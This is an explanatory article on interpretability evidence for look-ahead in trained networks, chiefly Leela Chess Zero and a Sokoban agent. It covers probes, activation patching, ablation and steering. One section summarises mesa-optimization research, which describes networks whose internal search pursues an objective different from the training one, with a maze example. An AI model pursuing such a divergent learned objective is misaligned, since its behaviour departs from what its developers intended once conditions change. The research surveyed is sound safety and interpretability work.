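# Evidence of look-ahead and planning inside trained neural networks

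## What does it mean for a trained network to plan?

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights automatically, a little at a time, so that the network's outputs score better on some measure. Nobody specifies the steps the trained network should use to reach its answers, and for most networks nobody knows those steps in detail. In the past few years, researchers have looked inside networks that play chess, solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or write text. They report that some of these networks compute information about later steps and use it to choose the current one. This resembles planning, which programmers normally have to write explicitly.

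Chess is a convenient place to start because a chess engine can contain both a trained network and a hand-built planner that uses it.

### A chess engine in two parts

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its network takes in a chess position and runs it through a fixed series of layers. A forward pass is one run from input to output, and the activations are the numbers the network computes along the way. The weights are the same for every position, so anything the network computes about a particular position must be in the activations.

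A policy network takes a situation and outputs a probability for each available action. In Leela's network, a small set of final layers called the policy head gives each legal move a probability. A value head, attached to the same main body, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version with 15 layers and about 109 million weights, which keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

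The hand-built part is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give the rule it follows. Each round starts at the current position and walks down the tree, and at every position it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_a}$$

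Here $P_a$ is the probability the policy head assigns to move $a$, $N_a$ is the number of times the search has tried that move, $N$ is the sum of these counts over all moves in the position, $Q_a$ is the average of the evaluations below the move, and $c$ is a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits. A move gets more visits if it has led to good positions, or if the policy head gives it a high probability and the search has hardly tried it yet. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search then passes the result back up the path, flipping the sign at each turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. At the end, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

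The network can run without the search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tested a Leela network in three modes: the policy head alone, the value head alone (applied to the position after each legal move), and the full engine with 400 simulations of MCTS. The policy head alone is a strong player. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot that uses only the policy head and has ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs but below the best humans. The bot makes one forward pass per move, and no code outside the network looks ahead, so any look-ahead must happen within that pass.

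### One sacrifice, and the words for it

A puzzle from the same paper illustrates the vocabulary. Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White gives check by moving a knight to g6, where the pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take the knight, which moves the pawn off the h-file. White then plays the rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. This line is three moves long, counting each player's turn as a move, as the chess research does. It is the position's principal variation, the best line of play for both sides.

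White's first move gives up a knight for no immediate gain, but it is a good move because of the rook move two turns later.

MCTS finds the sacrifice by simulating the moves that follow it. The engine's built-in rules of chess serve as its transition model, a representation of how each action changes the state of the world. A plan is an internally represented sequence of future actions, here the knight move followed by the rook move, with the expected capture in between. The tree also contains other first moves, such as a quiet knight retreat, each with its own replies, and the search selects the line with the best evaluation. Search in the full sense means generating several candidate plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best.

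Look-ahead requires less than planning. A network only has to use a representation of a future step to choose the present one. Suppose that during the forward pass on the starting position, some activations encode "rook to h4" and raise the probability of the knight move. Then the network is looking ahead, even if it never represents a rival line. Jenner and colleagues distinguish the two terms because they studied positions with a single best line and did not test whether Leela compares several. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner describes an intermediate case in which a network follows one promising line and, if that line turns out badly, falls back on some safe move by rule of thumb. Such a network would be looking ahead, but arguably not searching.

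Three findings about this puzzle are possible, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of the next. The first is that a researcher can read "rook to h4" from the activations, even though nothing later in the network depends on it. The second is that the choice of the knight move depends on that information. The third, and the only one that is search, is that the network evaluates the sacrifice against other lines and outputs it because it came out best.

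Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning (training by reward) required an explicit model of the world, like the one over which DeepMind's MuZero runs its tree search. They would exclude an agent that has to act without such a model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement. Under its definition, an agent plans if it chooses actions by forming plans and evaluating them by their predicted consequences, however it makes those predictions. This is stricter than look-ahead because it requires some evaluation, but it doesn't specify how many plans the agent must consider.

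### The same answer from heuristics

A network could also output the knight move without representing any future move. One commenter under Jenner's post described how this could happen for the same sacrifice. Early in training, the network learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can get to the h-file. Further training adds exceptions. The move fails if Black has a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2 that guards h4. After enough games, the pattern with its exceptions is nearly always right. It has to take h4 into account, because whether the sacrifice works depends on what guards that square. So h4 would matter to the network's output whether or not the network represents future moves.

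They do behave differently on positions unlike any in the training data. If no training game showed a bishop blocking this particular mate, the learned pattern has no exception for it, and the network recommends a sacrifice that fails. A network that looked ahead could represent the rook on h4, apply what it has learned elsewhere about how bishops move, and detect the block.

Earlier research on networks of this type gives some general reason to take the heuristic account seriously. That research, which Jenner and colleagues cite, found that these networks tend to add up the results of many shallow computations and to improve their predictions gradually across layers. This is roughly what we would expect from a large collection of rules of thumb.

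Jenner replied to the commenter that the two accounts lie on a spectrum. A learned rule might hold only for those exact squares, or also for the mirror image with the king on a8. It might cover any rook mate on the h-file, then any rook mate, then a rook trapping a queen. Eventually "pattern" stops being a natural word for it. The commenter was unconvinced and argued that human calculation is a different activity from recognition, because it takes effort and finds deep combinations unlike anything the player has seen. Both are partly right. The spectrum is real, but a network's position on it still affects behaviour, because a mechanism that covers more cases will fail less often on new ones.

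### Optimizers outside, around and inside the network

Search is a kind of optimization, which connects the chess example to an older concern in AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the definition of an optimizer that most later work uses. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or the like for the ones that do best on an objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system."

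The definition concerns how a system works internally, so good results are not enough to meet it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle but runs no search for ways to do so, although the person who designed it did.

By this definition Leela involves at least two optimizers, training and MCTS, which both run outside the network. Training searches through possible weights for those that score well on the training measure, and it has finished before the game begins. MCTS searches through moves during the game, scores them by the estimated chance of winning, and calls the network for every new position. Hubinger and colleagues asked whether training might also produce a network that is itself an optimizer, so that the search runs inside the network. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that they take as the opposite of "meta", and they call the training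 procedure that produced it the base optimizer. The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, not a separate agent hidden inside it.

In the puzzle, a mesa-optimizer would have to represent the knight sacrifice and some alternatives, score them by an objective that it also represents, and output the highest-scoring move, within its own computation. Looking ahead along a single line would not be enough. Comparing several lines might not be enough either, because the definition also requires an explicit objective, and Jenner thinks Leela could carry out a chess-specific search without representing the goal of winning anywhere.

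The phrase "optimization moving into the weights" describes a change in where the looking ahead happens. In the full engine, it happens in code that a programmer wrote and can read. If the network comes to look ahead in its forward pass, part of that work follows a procedure that training has stored in the weights, which nobody wrote or can simply read. Hubinger and colleagues describe a choice between two levels of optimization. The base optimizer can do the work in advance by tuning heuristics that must serve every position, or the trained network can work out the best action for the position at hand. They expected most networks of the time to be collections of tuned heuristics. It seemed to them that such heuristics break down in chess, Go and shogi, which was why the best programs had a hand-written search attached. They argued that if someone did manage to train a plain reward-driven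 network to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

Leela's policy network now plays well in a single pass. It differs slightly from the case they had in mind because its training relies heavily on search, but it is close enough to make their conjecture worth checking.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" is concerned with networks that search because the objective of that search may differ from the one used in training. Training selects weights using the base objective. The network's own search selects outputs using the mesa-objective, which no programmer specifies. The two can agree throughout training and differ afterwards. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might navigate competently to the red objects.

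### What the networks learn from

The networks in these studies are often called "outcome-trained", meaning that training rewards results, such as a win, a solved level or a correct answer, without showing the network how to reach them. The label fits some of these networks better than others, and how well it fits affects how surprising it would be to find planning inside them.

The idea of planning fits the Sokoban agent best. In Sokoban, a player moves around a walled grid, here 8 by 8 squares, and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can be pushed but not pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one step of the game to the next. Their network has three layers, which it runs three times before each action. They trained it for 250 million steps of play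 by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of how actions change the game or a planning procedure. If it plans, then, it learned to do so by training a general-purpose network on reward.

Leela's policy head learns from something much richer. As Sandmann and colleagues explain, the training games come from self-play in which MCTS picks every move. For each position the search leaves a count of how often it visited each legal move, and dividing by the total turns the counts into a distribution $\pi(a) = N_a/N$. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy between that distribution and the policy head's output $p$:

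$$L = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

If 760 of 800 visits went to the knight sacrifice, the policy head's target for that move would be 0.95. Sandmann and colleagues found similar figures when they ran the self-play search on 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. The search stopped after a median of 809 visits and, on average, put 95.3% of its visits on the solution.

So the target already contains the product of look-ahead. The policy head can learn that a knight sacrifice can pay off from a search that evaluated hundreds of positions, rather than having to learn it from wins and losses. But the target gives only each first move's share of the search's visits, and omits the rest of the tree, including the rook on h4. Training pushes the network to reproduce in one forward pass what the search needed hundreds to find, but doesn't specify how. The network could use a large stock of patterns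 or some form of internal look-ahead.

The network that Jenner and colleagues examined is even further from learning by trial and error, since it was never part of a self-play loop. It learned by imitating an earlier model's search results. Later Leela-style networks have a similar origin. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes one released Leela network as the product of supervised distillation, meaning that it was trained to copy search outputs. *Chessformer* (2026) trained its models on a fixed set of games from a 2024 self-play run that searched 600 nodes per move. In early experiments for that project, the type of network that generated the games made almost no difference to playing strength, and the paper concludes that the strength of the searching player matters far more.

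Leela's value head, by contrast, is trained to predict the final result of the game. Because both heads share the main body of the network, both training targets shaped the layers that researchers examine for look-ahead.

Language models also begin with imitation. They learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text by people who often had the end of the sentence in mind as they wrote. Developers then train some models further on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several chains of thought for each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in successful chains more likely and those in failed chains less likely. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to Leela's training, since in both cases the results of a search are used to train the network that guided it. Sampling chains is a weaker search than MCTS, however. MCTS can correct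 a poor first guess by passing evaluations back up its tree, whereas sampling finds a successful chain only as often as the model already produces one, and if every sample fails, there is no success to reinforce.

A language model writes a chain of thought one token at a time, running one forward pass per token and adding each new token to the input for the next pass. Anyone can read a plan written in that text. It is harder to tell whether a single forward pass already represents words the model has yet to write.

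## What evidence separates planning from pattern matching?

A network that plans and a network that relies on learned patterns can give the same answer on most inputs. To tell them apart, researchers test the network under unusual conditions, read its activations, or change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Behavioural tests

One test is to give the network more time. In Sokoban, researchers hold the agent still at the start of a level, so that it sees the same board for several steps and its chosen actions have no effect. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) call these "thinking steps" in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. If the agent then solves more levels, the extra computation must have helped.

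A planner should benefit from extra passes, but so might other networks. The Sokoban network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring squares, and extra passes could help just by letting distant parts of the board affect each other. Bush and colleagues also note that complex learned heuristics might produce planning-like behaviour, which is why they went on to study the agent's activations. The test can also miss a planner that finishes its plan within the first pass, and it doesn't apply to Leela's policy network, which makes exactly one pass per move.

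Another behavioural test puts the network in unfamiliar situations, such as a bishop block absent from the training games, where narrow pattern matching should fail. But a broad heuristic may also work in new positions, and it is hard to be sure that a situation was absent from the training data.

### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. Researchers run the network on many inputs, save the activations and label each set with the fact of interest, such as the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a certain square. They train the probe on some of these examples and test it on the rest, leaving the network itself unchanged. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score, called a logit:

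$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

Here $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score.

Accuracy can be misleading because the Sokoban agent pushes boxes off only a minority of squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore report F1, which combines precision (the fraction of the probe's "left" predictions that are correct) with recall (the fraction of true "left" squares it identifies). Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all the possible predictions, so rare ones count as much as common ones.

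A probe's accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline, because the probe might be computing the answer itself. A chess position determines the best move, so a powerful enough classifier could calculate the move from almost any complete description of the board. Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, where it reached 15% accuracy, against 92% on the trained network. Bush and colleagues used probes trained on the raw Sokoban board as their baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a third baseline, which assigns random labels to the inputs. If the probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its success shows little about the network.

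### Why a successful probe is not enough

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model has just written 4, a probe could predict that it will write 10 three numbers later. The probe can do this because the output is regular, even though the model only adds two each time and doesn't plan ahead.

A probe can also read information that the network has computed but doesn't use. Huang and Chang showed this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), using an image network trained to count shapes. The network divides an image into patches and keeps separate activations for each. In the final layers, probes could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the activations of patches containing shapes. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced those activations with ones from an image with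 a different count, the network's answer stayed the same.

In the middle layers, by contrast, probes decoded the count poorly, but swapping the activations of a single shape could change the network's answer from one to two, even though that shape was present in both images. So a weak probe result doesn't show that the information is absent or unimportant.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap when they tested apparent planning in the language model Llama-3 8B. A probe predicted which animal the model would introduce in the next sentence of a story with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7. But when they swapped in activations from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model produced that animal less than 10% of the time.

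### Activation patching

The swap in these experiments is activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from a run on a different input. For the knight sacrifice, Jenner and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Make a "corrupted" copy of the position by changing one detail, such as adding or removing a piece.
2. Run Leela on the corrupted position and save its activations.
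3. Run Leela on the original position, but at one layer overwrite the activations for one square, say h4, with the saved ones.
4. Let the forward pass continue and measure how far the probability of the knight move falls.

This is repeated for every square and layer. A large fall means the overwritten activations held information that the network needed and that differed between the two positions.

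The choice of corruption determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of a language model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that represent the prompt's language. A corruption for studying look-ahead should affect a network that calculates the line but have little effect on a shallow rule of thumb. Jenner and colleagues generated many small random changes and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a smaller, weaker version of Leela. This filter is indirect because it selects for whatever the stronger network does better, which might include using better heuristics.

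Researchers often measure the effect in log-odds. If a move has probability $p$, its log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A move with a 50% probability has log-odds of 0. If a patch reduces the log-odds by 1.88, the average effect of one of the main interventions on Leela, the odds become $e^{-1.88}$, or about 0.153, and the probability becomes $0.153/1.153$, or about 13%.

Log-odds are useful because a probability close to 0% or 100% may barely change even when the network's support for a move changes a lot. A log-odds reduction of 1.88 always divides the odds by about 6.6, but it lowers a probability of 90% to 58% and one of 99% only to 94%. In both cases the network would still choose the same move.

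The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the original activations were necessary for the behaviour, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. If an output needs both components A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one repairs the output, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still works.

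Real networks contain backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which researchers disrupted one component and later components made up for about 70% of its effect. A component can therefore be important even if disrupting it changes the output only slightly.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation switches off one component, usually by setting its output to zero. It is less precise than patching because it removes everything the component carries, not just the difference between two chosen inputs. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, so some researchers use the component's average output instead.

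Ablation can still be very narrow. In Leela, an attention head moves information from one square of the board to another. Jenner and colleagues set to zero the number that controls how much information one head moves between two particular squares. For comparison, they also ablated the head's other 4,095 such numbers.

A related method uses a probe to decide what to remove. If the probe finds a fact along the direction $w$, researchers can subtract that part of the activations $h$:

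$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

If removing part of a network changes its behaviour, that part probably mattered. The part may still have mattered if the behaviour stays the same, because the network may have another copy of the information, as Barez and colleagues point out.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change what the network does. Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that brings a probe's score up to a target value $\alpha$:

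$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)\,\frac{p}{\|p\|^2}$$

Here $p$ is the probe's list of weights for one answer, such as "push left". If adding $p$ to the network's activations makes the agent push the box left, this is better evidence than a drop in performance, because almost any damage can make a network play worse. Bush and colleagues also compare their trained probes with random ones of similar size, to rule out the possibility that any large change to the activations would have the same effect. Even so, success shows only that a direction can control the behaviour, not that the network normally uses it that way.

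A further problem is that patching, ablation and steering can create activations that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations for some kind of input lie within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin, and include the points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the circle because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin.

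Patching can create unnatural activations. These may be harmless if later layers respond to them as they would to natural ones, but they might trigger a pathway that the network doesn't use on real inputs and give the expected result for the wrong reason. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that some kinds of patching can succeed through such a dormant pathway, while Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice.

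Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that researchers usually report an average effect without saying how uncertain it is. For a score between 0 and 1, the paper's simplest bound requires 738 independent tests to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Even with more tests, an average over difficult chess puzzles applies only to such puzzles and can't be extended to all positions.

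Each intervention has its own weaknesses, so a combination is more convincing than any one alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four results that would together be strong evidence for a mechanism: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the mechanism preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### Feature circuits

Researchers can guess where a chess or Sokoban network might store information about a square, but knowing where to look in a language model is harder. Its layers alternate between attention heads and blocks called MLPs, which process each position separately. Individual numbers inside an MLP often respond to several unrelated concepts.

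A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP. It learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input, but passes the information through a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde h' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The input is $h$, the active features are the non-zero entries of $z$, and $\tilde h'$ approximates the MLP's output. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features each. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely.

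To build a feature circuit for a particular input, researchers replace every MLP with its transcoder and add an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the activations. The remaining connections between features are linear, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each feature directly raises or lowers every later one. These effects map the paths from the input words, through the features, to the output.

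These calculations are exact only under those assumptions. The map omits any effect a feature has on attention patterns, the error terms remain unexplained, and the labels depend on human judgement. Hanna and Ameisen therefore also switch features off or amplify them in the real model, and do the same to randomly chosen features for comparison.

### Competing definitions of planning

Even perfect tools would leave some disagreement, because researchers don't mean the same thing by planning.

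| Definition | What it demands | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | The agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence | How many plans the agent must consider |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, causally represented plan | A simple probe predicts future actions, and changing the activations changes those actions to match | How the plan arose, and whether the network evaluated it |
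| Taufeeque and colleagues, search | The network generates several plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best | Nothing about comparison, though the plans may be partial and the evaluation approximate |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of a future word causes the model to write it later, and also shapes the words leading there | Any evaluation or comparison of alternatives |

Bush and colleagues turn their definition into a three-step test. They probe for concepts that could make up a plan, examine how the plan develops, and then intervene to check that the agent's behaviour depends on it. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans comes mainly from the second step, in examples where it seems to abandon a bad route for a better one. These examples are suggestive, but a network could also improve its plan through local corrections, without predicting where either route leads.

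Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a causally represented plan from search, so they can claim that a network has a plan without claiming that it searches. But their definition of a plan is easy to satisfy. A recurrent version of the model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 could arguably meet both conditions, even though it only adds 2 to a number stored in its activations. If someone changes the stored 4 to 10, the model continues with 12, 14 and 16, as a probe would now predict.

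Hanna and Ameisen's definition excludes this case because the future 10 in the counting model has no influence on the 6 and 8 before it. The definition requires a representation of a later word to affect both that word (forward planning) and the words before it (backward planning). Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" meets both conditions if it makes the model write "an" instead of "a", and then "accountant". A representation of "Austin" after "The capital of Texas" probably doesn't, because the model can predict "is" without knowing which city comes next.

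Backward planning resembles look-ahead in chess, where a representation of the later rook move would raise the probability of the knight move. Forward planning applies less well to chess, because the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied starts afresh with each position. A representation of "rook to h4" in the first pass therefore can't cause the rook move two turns later.

### Six tests, in order

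The first five tests below are ordered roughly by the strength of the claim they support about what a network computes, from weakest to strongest. The sixth concerns how much the result matters, and a network could pass it without passing all the others.

1. Decodable: a probe can read future actions or words from the activations, and does clearly better than the baselines. The counting model passes this test.

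2. Causally used: changing the representation of a future step changes the present choice in the expected way, and comparable random changes do not. This is enough for look-ahead.

3. Built from a transition model: the network works out the future step from a representation of what actions do. One way to check is to add an obstacle that training never placed there and see whether the plan changes as the rules of the game require. A stored sequence of moves would fail.

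4. Several candidates held: the network represents at least two alternative plans for the same situation, either together or one after another. A single plan that becomes more accurate over time is weak evidence, because the network may just be correcting its first guess.

5. Candidates compared by value: the network represents how good each alternative is, and changing those values changes which one it selects. Together with the fourth test, this establishes search. A mesa-optimizer must also represent the objective that the values measure.

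6. Decisive for the output: the result of the look-ahead or search determines what the network does. A process can be real and still lose to something else in the network, a possibility that Sandmann and colleagues investigate in Leela. A fall in a move's probability from 99% to 94% would show that the process contributes, but the network would play the same move without it.

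## Does the Leela chess network look ahead?

Jenner and colleagues studied a version of Leela that plays without any outside search. Each of its 15 layers has 24 attention heads, 360 in all, and updates 768 numbers for every square of the board. The policy head then scores each move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. Any information the network uses to score a move must therefore reach one of those two squares by the last layer.

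The researchers therefore guessed that if Leela represents its next move on that move's own squares, it might do the same for later moves. In the puzzle described earlier, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook mates on h4. Information about the mate might then be on h4 while the rook is still on d4.

The researchers first had to change the network slightly. The released version takes the last eight positions as input, so they would have had to invent a plausible history for every board they altered. Instead, they trained the network a little further until it behaved the same without any history. It remained as strong as before.

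### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

A player can handle many chess positions by rule of thumb, so the researchers wanted positions where this would be difficult. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has a single winning move and comes with a principal variation at least three moves long. Early results on tactics puzzles were noisy, and the effects were often small. Jenner wrote in his blog post that he suspected many of the puzzles were still easy to solve by pattern matching.

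The solution was to bring in a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 weights. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gives each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The first condition removes easy puzzles. The second is needed because the experiments look for a particular future move. If Leela gets a puzzle wrong, it may be looking ahead along a mistaken line, but nobody knows which one. The third makes the opponent's reply predictable. Otherwise, the player's next move would depend on which reply the opponent chose.

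About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on their experimental results. But they decided to filter out the easy puzzles only after earlier results were disappointing. Their results therefore cover the positions where look-ahead should be easiest to find, and are little help in judging how common it is. Jenner reported that the mechanisms were much rarer in random positions, and pointed out that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

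The filter also favours puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move. These make up 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. Usually the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as on g6. Sacrifices may be especially hard for the weak network.

### Choosing the altered boards

The researchers also used the weak network to choose the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program generates a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square. It keeps a candidate only if the change reduces Leela's probability for the correct move below 10% and lowers the weak network's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2. It also rejects changes that make the position much better for the player, because these often spoil the correct move just by making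 a better one available, such as taking a free queen. From the rest, it picks the candidate that changes the weak network's move probabilities the least.

In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, where a piece would block the mate. The change ruins the sacrifice. Leela's output reflects this, but the weak network's output hardly changes.

### The target square of the third move

The researchers then patched each square in each layer. In the knight puzzle, the most influential square was h6 in an early layer, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in a late one.

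Two of these are unsurprising. The boards differ only on h6, so at first their activations can differ only there. The policy head computes the knight move's score partly from g6, so changes there must matter at the end. But nothing in the network's design requires h4 to be important.

The same sequence appeared across the whole puzzle set. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The researchers compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares other than the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. Those largest effects averaged 0.55. A reduction of 1.88 takes a move from 50% to about 13%, while a reduction of 0.55 takes it to about 37%. The comparison is demanding because it uses whichever of the 61 squares mattered most in each puzzle.

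A learned pattern for this sacrifice would also have to check h4, as the commenter on Jenner's post argued. In the knight puzzle, however, the researchers changed h6, not h4. A rule such as "don't sacrifice if something is on h6" could carry that information straight from h6 to g6, but the change has a large effect through h4. We would expect this if Leela works out on h4 whether the rook move succeeds and then uses the answer on g6. A learned pattern might still collect its exceptions on h4, so the result favours look-ahead without ruling out the heuristic account.

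The effect also varies a lot between puzzles, which the averages don't show. In *38.3*, an episode of Filan's podcast on AI risk (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that some puzzles show practically no effect even after the filtering. He had looked at some of these by hand and thought he could explain them, but he accepted that readers might not find this convincing. Where there was an effect, it was often large, with a move's probability falling from 50% or 60% to about 10%.

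### The missing reply

Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the target square of the second move, the opponent's reply, even when they looked separately at puzzles where it differs from the target square of the first. We might expect an effect if Leela follows the line move by move, because later moves can depend on the reply. In the knight puzzle, rook to h4 is mate only because the black pawn has left h7.

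They suggest two possible reasons. The reply may be too obvious to need much computation, since the filter selected for obvious replies. Or patching may be the wrong test. If patching makes Leela miss the opponent's best reply, the sacrifice looks no worse than before, so its probability need not fall.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the patching on the same network and also found no significant direct effect for the reply's square, but he could decode the opponent's moves from the activations using probes. Jenner also mentions an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, which the team never studied systematically. So Leela probably does represent the reply, but nobody has shown that its choice of move depends on that representation. This is a gap in the evidence because the third move in a forced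 line only makes sense after the second.

### L12H12, a head that carries information back

If Leela represents the rook move on h4, something has to carry that information to g6, where it can affect the knight move. To find it, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head separately. One head had a much larger average effect than the rest: L12H12, or head 12 of layer 12. (The numbering starts at 0, so the last layer is layer 14.)

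For each position, an attention head computes a 64-by-64 table of numbers that set how much information moves from each square to each other square. In L12H12, the entry for moving information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square is often large, and in 29.8% of the puzzles it is the largest of all 4,096 entries. This happens within a single forward pass, and the researchers describe it as moving information "backward in time" because the information goes from a later move's square to an earlier one's.

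They then set that one entry to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. The network has about 1.5 million such entries (360 heads with 4,096 each), so such a large effect from a single entry is striking and hard to explain as general damage. But in most puzzles the reduction was smaller than 1.5. Either the information has other routes in those puzzles, or Leela's choice depends on it less.

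The result also depends heavily on sacrifices. When the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the single entry has less effect than zeroing the other 4,095, the reverse of the main result, and the head as a whole matters much less. Cruz found the same pattern when he sorted the puzzles by which of their moves share a target square. When only the first two moves shared a square, patching L12H12 lowered the log-odds by 0.73 on average, more than patching any other head did. When all three squares were different, no head had a strong effect. He also found that L12H12 matters more in puzzles that end in checkmate.

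L12H12 therefore looks like a specialised part that helps with sacrifices, especially mating ones. Jenner and colleagues also found the other effects, including the importance of the third move's target, in puzzles without a shared square, but they were generally weaker there. If Leela looks ahead in those positions, it must get the information to the first move's square by a mechanism nobody has yet identified.

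### Heads that follow the pieces

A network that looks ahead also needs to work out what a future move would achieve. Leela has attention heads, which the researchers call piece movement heads, whose tables resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. In a "knight head", for example, each square exchanges information mainly with the squares a knight's move away. The researchers inspected random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers. They left out kings because the puzzles contain few king moves, and pawns because different heads seem to handle their moves and their captures. Queens have at most a handful of dedicated heads, perhaps because Leela combines rook and bishop heads for them.

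The researchers suspected that these heads help to work out the consequences of moves that are still in the future. Suppose the third move puts a rook on a new square. Information leaving that square through the rook heads could tell the rest of the network what a rook there would attack. They tested this as follows:

1. Find the piece that makes the third move and the square where it lands.
2. In the heads for that type of piece, set to zero every entry that carries information out of that square.
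3. Leave alone the entry leading to the square the piece comes from, so that Leela can still represent the third move itself.
4. Measure the log-odds of the correct first move.

In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in the heads for other types of piece had little effect, as did cutting off a random square. The control with other pieces is especially useful because it blocks information from the same square. If Leela were only using general facts about that square, blocking them in knight heads should matter about as much as blocking them in rook heads, but the effect depends on which piece will be there two turns later.

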